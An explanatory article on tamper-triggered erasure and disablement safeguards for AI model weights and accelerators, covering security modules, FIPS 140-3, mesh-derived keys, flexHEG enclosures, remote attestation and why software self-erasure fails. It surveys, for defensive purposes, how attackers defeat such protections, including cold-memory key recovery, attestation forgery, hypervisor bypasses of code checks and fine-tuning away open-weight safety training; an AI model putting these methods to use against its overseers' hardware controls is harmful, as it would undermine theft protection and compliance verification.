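# Self-destruct and data-erasure safeguards in AI systems

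## What counts as tampering and what a device can do about it

A tamper-triggered safeguard detects interference with a computer system and responds automatically by erasing data, disabling hardware or stopping a program. Banks and armed forces have used such safeguards for decades to protect encryption keys, and researchers now propose them for the machines that hold advanced AI models. In the basic case, a thief takes a server from a data centre to a workshop and opens it to copy an AI model stored on one of its drives. The safeguard is meant to make the model unusable before the thief can copy it.

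As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a leading company's model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But the report estimates that such a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and it warns that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

### The parts that could be destroyed

The thief wants the model's weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that training adjusts until the model performs well. They hold all of its abilities. RAND, an American research organisation, calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work, because whoever has them can use the model almost without restraint. The weights are stored as ordinary files, and a trillion of them at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a single drive.

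Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a far smaller set of examples. It changes the weights slightly but can change the model's behaviour a great deal. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write better discharge notes, and a thief might fine-tune the same model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Fine-tuning and running a model both require direct access to its weights, so *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI companies against the most capable states, confines both to isolated enclaves.

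Encryption scrambles a file using a key, a short string of random bits. If the encryption is sound, there is no practical way to recover the original file without the key. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026), a design for running models on small devices outside data centres, assumes that an attacker can easily obtain the encrypted model. It protects the model by letting only a walled-off part of the processor read the key. A 256-bit key occupies 32 bytes, so a device can destroy it almost instantly, whereas overwriting two terabytes takes at least minutes.

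Encryption doesn't usually protect a model while it is running, however, because an accelerator (the specialised chip that does the arithmetic) normally has to work on decrypted weights. Thiergart and colleagues therefore call for tamper protection around the computing cores and memory that hold unencrypted data. If a thief unplugs the server, the readable copy in memory soon fades and only the encrypted file on the drive remains, which is useless to the thief unless the key is stored in the same machine. A server that is still running is much more valuable to the thief because its memory still holds the readable weights.

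Weights and keys are only part of what a safeguard might destroy.

| Part | Where it sits | Do copies usually exist? | Can the owner undo the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Files on drives; accelerator memory while the model runs | Yes, often on many machines | Yes, from any copy; otherwise only by training again |
| Encryption keys | A protected chip or a separate key server | Sometimes, as a guarded backup | Only from a backup; without one, the encrypted data are lost too |
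| AI accelerator | A circuit board in the server | No, but replacements are for sale | Yes after a reversible lock; no after physical damage |
| Running process | Working memory | Often, as parallel instances | Yes, by restarting, minus unsaved work |
| Stored conversations | The provider's databases, sometimes the user's device | Usually, in backups | Only from a backup |
| Logs | The server, often also a central log store | Often | Only from a copy |

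The existence of other copies limits what a safeguard inside one device can achieve (see the column on copies). Companies serve a model from rented accelerators, shared data centres and sites far apart, as *CloakLM* (2026) describes, and the same weight files stay unchanged through millions of requests. The owner therefore loses almost nothing by erasing one server's copy, and doing so can leave someone who steals that server without the weights. But erasure doesn't help against an intruder who has already copied the files over the network from another machine. A device also can't erase what the staff know. RAND observes in a later report that developers can gather weights onto a few secured servers, but research insights are also in documents, conversations and people's heads.

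A designer can build a system to keep few conversations and logs, so that there is little to destroy. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the server system that handles the heavier AI requests from iPhones, deletes a user's data once it has returned the reply and has no general-purpose logging. Each server also encrypts its data volume with random keys that it never saves and replaces at every reboot, so a restart makes the volume's earlier contents unreadable whether or not anyone has tampered with the machine.

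### Evidence, resistance and response

Tampering means any unauthorised physical or digital change to a device, program or model, or an attempt to read its secrets. Stealing a server is not tampering until the thief tries to alter it or read its secrets. It is not always obvious whose authorisation counts. In a bank, the safeguard protects the machine's owner. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) discusses chips that would report on their owners' AI training or limit it. In that case the likely attacker is the owner, who lawfully possesses the chip and can work on it undisturbed.

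Engineers distinguish three properties that product brochures tend to confuse. The classic account is Steve Weingart's *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (2000), written at IBM. One property is tamper resistance, which makes interference difficult, as a bank vault does, but does not necessarily detect it. Weingart's example is the steel case of a cash machine, though he notes that thieves had begun to drag whole machines away with chains and four-wheel-drive vehicles. If an attacker neatly replaces the material he removed, the owner of a device that is only tamper-resistant may never learn of the break-in.

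Tamper evidence only makes interference visible afterwards, so it is useful only if someone checks for it. *Tamper Evidence* (Smith, 2011) defines it as an irreversible physical change that an auditor can later observe. Seals are the familiar example, though Smith says they are often easy to defeat. Weingart describes another example, a white paint that bleeds red when scratched.

Tamper response is an automatic action that follows detection. Weingart compares it to a burglar alarm, except that an isolated device cannot count on anyone coming when the alarm sounds, and so it may have to erase its secrets on the spot. ("Tamper-proof" is a fourth word in circulation. Engineers, Smith reports, regard it as merely an aspiration.)

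Which of these helps depends on what the attacker fears. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes tamper-evident casings as useful where inspectors can examine the chips and misuse doesn't have to be prevented immediately. That could suit a company or government that wants to be seen keeping an agreement. The burglar in the workshop faces no inspection, so a broken seal doesn't matter to him. Resistance will slow him down, but he has all week, so only a response changes what he ends up with.

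### Erasing, disabling and stopping

A response can do three quite different things, and the word "self-destruct" covers all of them badly.

The usual way to erase a device's data is zeroization, which immediately erases the keys and other secrets held inside it. If those keys protected a larger body of data, destroying them also makes that data unreadable, which is called cryptographic erasure. Erasure leaves the hardware working, so a thief can still run another model on a stolen server.

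Disablement stops hardware from working, temporarily or permanently. O'Gara and colleagues consider this harder than erasure, because a device can delete information but has to physically break or lock a function. Their options include blowing tiny fuses that encode calibration values the chip's connections need, igniting a film of reactive particles on the silicon's surface, and using acid or high voltage. These methods may leave the data intact. If the weights are unencrypted on a separate drive, a thief can plug that drive into another computer even if the accelerator is ruined.

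Shutdown stops a running program and leaves its files intact. Anyone who holds the files and suitable hardware can start it again.

These three responses can overlap. O'Gara and colleagues suggest deleting the key that a chip needs to boot, which erases a few bytes and also disables an expensive piece of hardware. It still matters which of the three a proposal uses, because recovering from a mistake could require a restart, a restored backup or a new accelerator, depending on the response.

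AI hardware today seems to have few of these protections. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found limited evidence that they work in practice, and described fitting them to modern accelerators at an acceptable price as an unsolved problem. The security features on sale address a different threat. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that Intel's technology for shielding a customer's data from the cloud provider's software relies on the provider not attacking the hardware physically, and Thiergart and colleagues say the same of commercial AI accelerators in general. The device that would come closest to protecting against the burglary is a "secure weight module", which would store the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant boundary. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still listed it as a proposal in July 2026.

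### Four links, any of which can fail

For most of the history of secret-keeping, protecting secrets from capture depended on a person destroying them in time. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* describes how navies weighted their codebooks so that sailors could throw them overboard, and how the Russians printed code pads on cellulose nitrate so that they would burn fast. Surprise attacks kept defeating these safeguards because the person had no time to act, so designers built cipher machines that lost their key settings when someone opened the case.

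An automatic safeguard needs a sensor, a rule for deciding when a reading counts as an attack, an action, and a source of power. The early security modules that banks used for customers' PINs had about the simplest version possible. Their makers ran the key memory's power supply through switches on the lid, so lifting the lid cut the power and erased the keys. Because the rule treated every opening of the lid as an attack, the keys were also erased whenever a maintenance crew changed the batteries, and the bank's staff had to reload the keys.

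An attacker could get past the sensor in that design by cutting through the casing and leaving the lid shut. Makers added light detectors and tilt switches, but maintenance engineers proved difficult to stop because they could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next.

A working sensor is no help if the rule for acting on its readings is wrong. X-rays can burn the contents of some memory chips into place, so that neither cutting the power nor overwriting will remove them. Designers can fit a radiation sensor to detect this attack. Weingart explains that the cheap kind measures intensity at each moment and keeps no running total. A rule that fires above a set intensity will miss an attacker who uses a weak source for a long time. Good rules can also set different responses for different events. Weingart would have a device only halt when its supply voltage sags, as happens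 in any ordinary power-down, but erase its critical data when the surrounding temperature leaves the safe range.

A device may respond to tampering too late. Weingart describes shaped explosive charges that penetrate a package at up to 25,000 feet per second (about 7.6 kilometres per second) and can wreck the erasing circuit before it cuts power to the memory. The attacker might then have between a few seconds and a minute to get in and reconnect the memory before its contents decay.

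A circuit that overwrites memory needs electricity while someone is taking the machine apart. O'Gara and colleagues propose a battery inside the protected casing, plus a capacitor that triggers the response if the battery is about to run out. The lid-switch design avoids this problem because losing power erases the keys, but this means that a flat battery erases them too.

All four links must work, so the chain is less reliable than any one of them. If each link worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work about 81% of the time (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). Even that is optimistic against a deliberate attacker, who will target the weakest link. O'Gara and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, having several safeguards check and trigger one another so that an attacker cannot study and defeat them one at a time.

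### Four borderline cases

A broken seal on a server rack provides only tamper evidence. The seal is a kind of sensor, but an inspector has to supply the rule for responding, the action and the energy to carry it out, and may not arrive for a month, or at all.

A phone that erases itself after too many wrong passcodes (ten, on an iPhone with the option switched on) has the full chain: a counter, a limit, the destruction of a key, and the phone's own battery. Guessing a passcode is an attempt to read secrets, so it counts as tampering even if nobody opens the phone. The response erases the data but leaves the phone working. But the counter registers only wrong guesses, which can come from a thief, a toddler, a forgetful owner or a police officer with a search warrant. In the last case, the wipe may destroy evidence.

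A company that switches off a model in its own data centre is not tampering with it, because the operator has the authority to do so. The process stops, and the weights stay on the drives. Such an off switch does not protect against theft, although people sometimes speak as if it did. It can stop only the copies on machines that the operator controls, and a stolen copy is on someone else's machine.

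The hardest case for the definitions is the stranger who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can obtain, and fine-tunes it until its safety training is gone. Whether this is tampering depends on the licence. Developers publish weights largely so that others can adapt them, so most changes are authorised, but removing the safeguards may not be. The label makes little practical difference, because the developer can't detect the change or act on the stranger's computer. The security researcher Justin Cappos told CBS News in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that safeguards on such a model are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. Any tamper response would have to be part of the weights. Some researchers are attempting this with self-destructive models, which they train so that harmful fine-tuning ruins the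 model's general abilities. Even if this works, the stranger can start again from a fresh copy of the original download.

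## Erasing data by destroying its key

Erasing the key to an encrypted model is much faster than overwriting the model itself. A circuit can wipe a 32-byte key in well under a second, while a drive that writes five gigabytes a second needs 400 seconds, or nearly seven minutes, to replace two terabytes of weights with zeros. A thief who cuts the power after two minutes of overwriting would still have 70% of the file.

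Overwriting data may also fail to erase it. Flash drives spread writes across their memory cells to keep any one cell from wearing out early, so a command to overwrite a file may fill fresh cells and leave the old data in place. Ross Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* describes how, in 2005, the researcher Sergei Skorobogatov recovered data from flash memory that had been erased several times. A designer who only has to erase a key can keep it in a type of memory that loses its contents quickly.

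Destroying the key also affects copies that the device can't reach. If an intruder has already copied the encrypted weights over the network, his copy becomes useless at the same moment as the owner's. He can't realistically guess the key, because there are about 10⁷⁷ possible 256-bit keys, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all.

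### When losing the key means losing the data

Destroying the key erases data only if the owner encrypted every copy from the start. If a company saves readable snapshots of a model on a scratch drive during training and encrypts only the finished version, a thief who has the drive can still read a snapshot that may be a day older than the final model. Encrypting a file late has a similar weakness on a flash drive, where the readable original may survive in old memory cells.

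Every copy of the key must also be destroyed. Owners sometimes keep a backup so they can recover from a false trigger, but then the erasure is only as secure as the backup. Banks used to split a master key into two or three parts and keep them in separate safes controlled by separate departments. But Anderson writes that managers who thought technical work was beneath them often handed all the parts to the visiting engineer. One dishonest engineer had managers type the parts into a laptop that was logging the input.

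A chip can also keep an accidental copy of a key, because memory that holds the same bits for years can retain a physical trace of them. In one security module that had used the same master keys for years, about 90% of the relevant bits returned to their old values when the memory was next powered up. That was enough to recover the keys. If 90% of a 56-bit key is right, a common length in banking at the time, about six bits are wrong, and a computer can quickly try all of the roughly 37 million ways to choose up to six bits out of 56. Designers can reduce this burn-in by inverting the stored bits at intervals so that no cell holds one value for long.

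Decrypted copies in working memory are the hardest to avoid, since accelerators normally compute on readable weights. Destroying the key on a running server leaves the weights in the accelerator's memory intact, so the safeguard must also cut the power. Even then the data take time to fade. In 2008 Alex Halderman and colleagues showed that the memory in ordinary computers keeps its contents for several seconds without power, and longer in the cold, which often let them read encryption keys. Anderson warns that some products keep a disk's master key in a protected chip but copy it to main memory as soon as the user enters the right password.

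### Inside a tamper-responding module

In the early 2000s banks used the IBM 4758, a security module on a plug-in circuit board. It was the first commercial product to pass evaluation at the highest level of the US government's tamper standard, and researchers have described its design in detail.

The outer layer is a block of urethane containing a mesh, a sheet with four overlapping zigzag lines that conduct electricity. A sensing circuit checks the lines constantly, and its reading changes if a drill breaks one. The lines have nearly the same chemistry as the urethane, so an attacker who cuts in has trouble finding them.

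An aluminium shield under the mesh blocks radio signals that could reveal what the processor is computing. A slot cut in the shield would act as an antenna, so IBM put the shield inside the mesh, where nobody could cut it without setting off the sensors. A filter on the power supply stops similar signals from leaking out along the cable.

The processor and the keys are in the middle of the module. The keys are held in static RAM, which needs power to keep its contents, so a battery supplies it when the module is unplugged. The sensors also run on battery power, so they still work when the module is in a lorry or a thief's workshop.

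Designers add temperature sensors because cutting the power doesn't erase cold memory quickly. Below about −20 °C, static RAM can keep its contents for several seconds without power, and at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, for minutes. The module therefore has to erase its keys while it is still cooling. Voltage sensors protect against attacks that briefly disturb the power supply to make a processor skip a security check and accept software it should have rejected.

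If any reading leaves its permitted range, a small circuit cuts the power to the key memory. In some designs it also connects the supply line to ground, which drains the remaining charge. This process, called zeroization, leaves the encrypted data outside the module intact but unreadable. Some military devices also destroy the memory chip itself with a small thermite charge inside a steel can.

One weakness is that memory chips vary unpredictably in how long they keep their contents without power, even within a product line. Makers of security modules buy these chips from other companies. Anderson notes that a module could pass an erasure test with one make of chip and fail it a year later with the same make, because retention time doesn't matter to the chip's manufacturer.

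### What FIPS 140-3 requires

A buyer can't easily test a sealed module, so governments arrange for laboratories to do it. The US standards agency, NIST, published the American standard, FIPS 140-3, as *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). It applies to federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive but unclassified information. Accredited laboratories test each product, and a joint American and Canadian programme validates it.

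FIPS 140-3 has four levels and takes the physical requirements for each from an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2012), which covers settings from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected location. The table below combines summaries of those requirements from AMD's white paper *Physical Security* and a chart by atsec (2019), a company that tests such modules.

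| Level | Physical protection | Response to tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | None |
| 2 | Opaque covering; tamper evidence | None |
| 3 | Strong enclosure or coating; protection from direct probing; sensors on covers and doors | Immediate zeroization if someone tampers with a cover or door |
| 4 | Sensors around the whole enclosure; protection against abnormal conditions and induced faults | Immediate zeroization if someone breaches the enclosure at any point |

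A level 3 module has a strong casing, but it may not detect an attacker who breaks through a wall of the casing instead of opening a door. Level 3 manufacturers can either build in protection against extreme temperatures and voltages or show by testing that these conditions don't compromise the module. At level 4, the highest level, they must build in the protection.

Zeroization covers only unprotected secrets, and ISO/IEC counts an encrypted key as protected. A module can therefore hold thousands of encrypted keys and erase only the master key that decrypts them. Under the standard, a module also gets a separate level in each of eleven areas, including physical security, so a buyer who cares about tampering should check the physical security level.

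FIPS 140-3 replaced FIPS 140-2, which dated from 2001. In September 2026 the remaining FIPS 140-2 validations moved to the historical list, which NIST tells agencies not to base purchases on. A device with only an old level 4 certificate is no weaker than before, but it no longer has a current validation. The main change in FIPS 140-3 concerns attacks that take measurements from a module without opening it.

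NIST warns that meeting the standard does not ensure that a particular module is secure. Its examples of attackers are hackers, political activists and economic competitors, and the main aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain. That is hard to achieve when a device holds something as valuable as a leading AI model. *AI Security Priorities* points out that the standard wasn't explicitly written to cover hostile states and calls for a tougher specification. It reports that leading firms estimate tamper resistance against states would take between 18 months and four years to develop.

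### What laboratory attacks have shown

Published attacks suggest that level 4 devices, the highest level, are much harder to attack than level 3 devices. Anderson writes that under the earlier versions of the standard, experts often found level 3 devices easy to attack. But he and his students worked on the level 4 IBM 4758 from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way to attack its hardware. The design of the sensing mesh also matters. In 2018 Skorobogatov reached a live, battery-powered chip behind sensing wires set in resin, an older and simpler arrangement than IBM's printed mesh.

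Most successful attacks on expensive modules have gone through their software. Anderson and his colleague Mike Bond found that a programmer with access to the computer hosting a 4758 could send it a series of permitted commands that made it reveal PINs or keys. In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a flaw in another company's module that let them install their own software and download all its secrets. Neither attack touched the enclosure, so the tamper sensors had nothing to detect. An attacker could extract an AI model from behind a perfect mesh in the same way if the software that serves the model has a similar bug.

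Only four devices had the highest FIPS 140 rating when James Petrie and Onni Aarne wrote *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* in April 2025. IBM and Private Machines sold them, and nobody had publicly broken one. Petrie and Aarne still think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate. That cost may hardly matter to someone stealing a model, because one opened server could hold all the weights. A government trying to evade a limit on AI training might have to open thousands of enclosures, so the cost of each would matter much more.

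### Keys made from the enclosure itself

A module with active sensors needs power for its whole life, including years in storage. The alternative is to store no key and compute it from the hardware whenever the device starts. Tiny manufacturing differences give each piece of hardware its own electrical properties. A circuit that turns measurements of these properties into a key is called a physically unclonable function, or PUF. Most PUFs measure a memory chip, but Petrie and Aarne suggest measuring a conductive mesh inside the enclosure's wall.

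Each time it starts, the device measures the mesh, computes the key and decrypts its data. Once the power is off and the memory has lost its contents, the device no longer holds the key. If someone then drills through the wall, the mesh's electrical properties change, so the next measurement produces a different key and the data stay unreadable. Because the damage makes the original key unrecoverable, the device needs no battery or always-on sensor.

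However, heat and ageing shift the measurements slightly, and a single wrong bit makes a key useless, so the device needs an error-correcting code to remove small differences. The code also hides small amounts of damage. If it can correct ten wrong bits, a hole that changes only eight will go unnoticed. The designer has to set a tolerance high enough to allow for changes caused by heat and ageing, but low enough to detect a hole made by a very fine drill.

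A structure-derived key gives less protection while the device is running, because the key exists and the data may be readable. Measuring the mesh again might take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in about a millisecond, so Petrie and Aarne suggest combining the two. They also warn that a well-equipped laboratory might read the key from the chip's wiring while the device is using it. They propose placing the wiring where nobody can reach it without first destroying the mesh.

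What the key unlocks also matters. If it unlocks a model's weights, damage to the enclosure makes that copy of the weights unreadable. If the aim is to disable the accelerator, the key must unlock something the chip needs to run, such as its firmware (the low-level software that operates it). But an attacker who obtains that firmware once can restore every chip they have opened, and a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

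### An enclosure for AI accelerators

Petrie and Aarne propose "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (flexHEG), which would let an AI developer prove how it uses its accelerators without revealing its models. Each accelerator would have a small extra processor that checks the accelerator's work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure would stop the owner from interfering with that processor.

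For claims about the past, the enclosure only has to show evidence of tampering. Suppose a country claims that none of its 10,000 accelerators took part in a prohibited training run last year. The processors provide signed records, and inspectors check the enclosures before relying on the records. If the country had tampered with 2% of the devices, inspectors who examined 200 at random would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98), assuming they recognise tampering when they see it. That risk could deter a government that wants to cheat secretly.

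Evidence of tampering is not enough to enforce a promise about the future. The same country could keep its enclosures intact for a year, then openly break them all, remove the extra processors, and be left with 10,000 working accelerators and no restrictions on them. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the enclosure to disable the accelerator permanently before anyone can get around the rules. Erasing the keys inside it might not be enough, since a chip can often compute without them.

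Some ways of disabling a chip can be added to existing hardware. For example, a capacitor charged during normal operation could release a destructive voltage into critical components without any change to the main chip. Alternatively, a manufacturer could scatter thousands or millions of one-time switches through the chip and design it to work only while they are in the right positions. Petrie and Aarne consider this highly effective, but the switches would have to be included from the start.

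If the purpose is to protect secret data, the enclosure should erase the data and keys. The owner needs to know that it has done so, because otherwise someone might put a compromised accelerator back into service. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that staff can investigate any that stop sending it.

The flexHEG proposal discusses two ways to detect a breach. One is to measure a mesh's resistance or capacitance, as in a bank's module. The other is to fill the enclosure with radio waves and check for changes in how they reflect. When the proposal was written, researchers had tested a prototype of the radio method only against metal probes. A flexHEG prototype measured an accelerator's power use, which tests the proposal's monitoring but not its enclosure.

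### Heat, cables, repairs and scale

A bank's module can be a solid block because it produces little heat. An Nvidia B200, a recent AI accelerator, produces up to 1,200 watts of heat. An Nvidia NVL72 rack holds 72 accelerators that need liquid cooling. If the enclosure goes between the chip and its cooling plate, it must be very thin and conduct heat very well. A larger enclosure can also hold the cooling plate, but the heat then has to get out through the enclosure's wall.

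Air cooling needs openings, and an attacker could insert tools through them. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with a metallic foam that lets air through but has no straight path to the inside, and using radio sensing to detect changes in the foam. With liquid cooling, pipes could cross the enclosure wall through a similar barrier, or the coolant could stay in a closed loop inside and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

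Cables also have to cross the wall, and they carry far more data than a bank's module ever handles. An Nvidia H100 exchanges up to 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring accelerators. Anyone could tap those cables outside the enclosure, so the traffic has to be encrypted. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte, and the H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. The cost is then

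(900 × 10⁹ × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%

of the chip's computing power, or a similar share of energy and board space if dedicated hardware does the work. Encrypting the traffic between the chip and its own memory, about three terabytes a second, would cost about 11%. It is therefore cheaper to keep the memory inside the enclosure, and cheaper still to put a whole group of accelerators in together.

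The need for repairs favors smaller enclosures. For security, nobody should open a sealed enclosure, but the more accelerators it contains, the sooner one of them will fail. If 5% failed each year (an invented figure), a sealed rack of 72 would have about a 97% chance of at least one failure in its first year and would lose about 16 accelerators in five years. The owner could install spares and let the system work around failures. Petrie and Aarne think this would be easier in a rack like the NVL72, where the accelerators connect through a central hub, than in Google's grid-like layouts, where a failed chip disrupts the routes between others. A larger enclosure also gives an attacker more surface to work on and more accelerators if the attack succeeds.

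A data centre may contain hundreds of thousands of accelerators, so even small costs add up. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might typically accept a 1–2% cost increase, or 5% if regulation demanded it. Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. They estimate that adding the hardware to all leading chip designs might take one to four years, and that older chips would take a further 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for the most advanced AI development. If manufacturers had started in April 2025, the changeover would have finished between about the end of 2028 and early 2033, but Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027. Partly for this reason, they favour parts that can be fitted to existing accelerators, beginning with enclosures that only show evidence of tampering. They think engineers could adapt existing methods for these enclosures in two to ten person-years.

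### Two designs from 2026

The secure weight module would avoid some of these problems by using a new chip. In *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, experts ranked the module eighth in importance among measures to protect AI. It would hold a model's weights and run the model without an operating system or general-purpose instructions. Its memory would have two parts, one for the weights and one for inputs and outputs, with fixed connections that give the weights no route out. A separate monitor would check that the chip performed only valid operations.

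The design is meant to address software attacks like those on bank modules as much as physical attacks such as drilling. In current systems that shield a running model, a flaw in any one of dozens of components can expose the weights. A simpler chip has fewer places for such flaws, and engineers might be able to prove mathematically that its main protections work. The design would still need a powerful accelerator inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, which is much harder to build than an ordinary security module. The agenda gives a suggested target of less than 10% performance loss and an estimate of several years before the complete device reaches production.

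Even a perfect module would not prevent theft by distillation, in which a customer asks a model a very large number of questions and trains a second model to imitate the answers. The weights never leave the module, so a tamper sensor has nothing to detect. *AI Security Priorities* treats this as an open problem and suggests limiting the detail in outputs and watching for suspicious patterns of questions.

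AMD's Versal TR chips, announced in November 2026, are closer to being a product. They are variants of AMD's chips for running AI in equipment outside data centres, and their intended markets include defence, finance and industrial infrastructure. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, AMD bonds a second chip full of sensors to the back of the main one. The main chip won't start if someone tampers with it or removes the sensor chip. This disables the chip but doesn't necessarily erase any data.

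The back of a chip needs protection because infrared light passes through silicon, so a laboratory can observe the chip at work, or disturb it with a laser, without touching the meshes that protect the front. In September 2026 AMD described how a researcher had recovered part of the protected configuration data of an older AMD chip by observing it optically. The company said the chip was not designed to resist such attacks, and it recommended protective enclosures for customers at high risk. Versal TR builds some of the protection of an enclosure into the chip package, which should make it easier to buy and install.

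AMD cautions that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof" and that the protection covers only specified kinds of physical attack. TechRadar expects the first samples in the second half of 2027, so independent laboratories can't test the claims before then. The announcement does not affect AMD's server processors.

### Releasing a key only to a machine that proves its state

An owner can also keep the key off the machine until it is needed. The weights stay encrypted on the machine's drive, and a separate key server releases the key only after checking the machine, a process called remote attestation.

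The chip's maker typically gives each chip its own secret signing key at the factory. When the machine starts, it computes a short fingerprint of each important piece of software before running it. The key server sends the machine a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the fingerprints. The signature shows that the answer came from a genuine chip, and the random number shows that the answer is new, not a recording. If the fingerprints match an approved list, the key server sends the decryption key in a form that only that chip can read. Changing even one character of the software changes its fingerprint, so the key server does not send the key.

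If a thief unplugs and steals such a server, it has to request the key again when it restarts, and the owner can set the key server to deny the request. This works even if the stolen machine never detected tampering, as long as it lost power and the key was never saved on it. However, legitimate machines can't restart without the key server either. Some proposals also require machines to renew their permission periodically.

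Routine software updates also cause trouble because they change the fingerprints, so the owner has to update the approved list at the right moment or lock out its own machines. *AI Security Priorities* adds that manufacturers have no common attestation format, although a single AI server often contains a processor from one company and accelerators from another.

Attackers can also forge the proof. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a way to forge attestations on AMD servers without physical access, and AMD listed firmware updates to fix it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. A second team used equipment that cost less than $200 to forge attestations on Intel hardware, with more limited effects on AMD's, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing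 defenses*. That attack required brief physical access to the server, which both companies said put it outside what their products were designed to resist.

Ordinary attestation verifies a machine's chips and software but gives little evidence of whether someone has opened the case. A key derived from the device's physical structure could add that evidence. Petrie and Aarne point out that if the device computes its signing key from the mesh around it, drilling through the mesh also destroys the device's ability to sign. The key server would then refuse a damaged machine even if its software was unchanged.

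## Why software alone cannot guarantee its own destruction

Secure enclosures and key servers are expensive, so an owner might prefer to put the safeguard in the software itself, such as a routine that deletes the model's files whenever it runs on an unfamiliar machine. This might stop a careless thief, but no such routine is certain to stop a careful one.

### The copying argument

The argument has three premises:

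1. A program is a string of bits, and so is a file of model weights.
2. Anyone who holds the bits can copy them before running them, and the copy works as well as the original.
3. Anyone who controls a machine controls everything that a program on it can read, including the clock, the network and the memory.

It follows that an erase routine destroys at most one copy, and only if the attacker lets it run.

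Suppose a thief steals two terabytes of decrypted weights, along with a program that contacts the owner every morning and deletes the weights if it gets no reply. The thief copies everything to a second drive, disconnects the computer from the network and starts the program. The next morning, the program gets no reply and deletes the weights from the first drive. He restores them from the second drive within minutes, and from then on he sets the clock back every night so the program never reaches its morning check.

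A weights file contains numbers and no instructions, so it can't erase itself. Any erase routine has to be in the program that loads the weights, and a thief can avoid it by loading them with a different program.

The argument is even stronger for an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Suppose there are 10,000 copies and an erase routine somehow had a 99.9% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all would be about 1 in 22,000 (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045), and anyone with a surviving copy could publish it again.

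Erase routines are still useful. A company can reliably delete files on machines it controls, and many thieves are careless. The argument only rules out a guarantee against someone who holds all the bits and controls the machine.

### Checks hidden in the program

An attacker who controls a machine gains little if he can't work out what to change. Programmers have therefore tried hiding many small checks in a program so that it stops working if anyone alters it.

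A single check is easy to remove. Chang and Atallah (2001) point out in *Protecting Software Code By Guards* that a program may put its user through a long registration procedure and then use one instruction to decide whether to run. An attacker only has to replace that instruction. They proposed a network of "guards", short pieces of code scattered through the program. Some guards compute a checksum (a number that changes if the code changes) over part of the program, and others overwrite altered code with a clean copy. A guard that detects a change might stop the program immediately, but it is better for the guard to cause a crash much later, which is hard to trace back to it.

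Guards can also check one another in a circle, so that an attacker has to disable all of them at once. Chang and Atallah's system inserted 144 guards into a video converter without making the file larger. They claimed only to "raise the bar", because an attacker with enough time could study the program and rewrite it from scratch. That delay is enough for a company that makes most of its money soon after a product's release.

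Four years later, van Oorschot, Somayaji and Wurster (2005) showed in *Hardware-assisted circumvention of self-hashing software tamper resistance* that an attacker can defeat such checks without looking for them. Guards read the program's code as data, and the processor separately fetches the same code to execute it. The guards work only if both operations get the same bits. The attack alters the operating system so that a guard reading an address gets the original code, but the processor gets the attacker's version when it executes the instruction at that address. Every checksum comes out right because it is computed from the original code, which never runs. The researchers built the attack for two families of processors and argued that it would work on most others. Adding more guards doesn't help, since the attack defeats all of them in the same way.

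Computer games provided a commercial example in 2026. Publishers had used a product called Denuvo for about a decade to stop people from altering and copying their games. According to TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses*, removing it could take months. The new attacks leave it in place and run a hypervisor, a layer of software underneath the operating system, which intercepts Denuvo's checks and returns false answers. A pirated copy of *Resident Evil Requiem* appeared within hours of the game's release. HotHardware's *DRM War Escalates as Hackers Crack Denuvo in All Single-Player Games* relayed reports that pirates could now crack or bypass every single-player game Denuvo had protected, except virtual-reality titles.

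Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* explains that players who use these bypasses have to turn off almost all of Windows' low-level security. That is a real drawback on a home computer, but not for a thief who buys a separate machine for the purpose. Denuvo's owner has promised countermeasures, and HotHardware suggests that they might detect a hypervisor from the processor's identifiers or from small delays. But a hypervisor can also falsify the identifiers and the clock used to measure those delays.

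Legal action may have had more effect. A group behind many of the bypasses disbanded in September 2026 after a member expressed concern about legal action, according to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026). A foreign intelligence service that had stolen an AI model would have less reason to fear a lawsuit.

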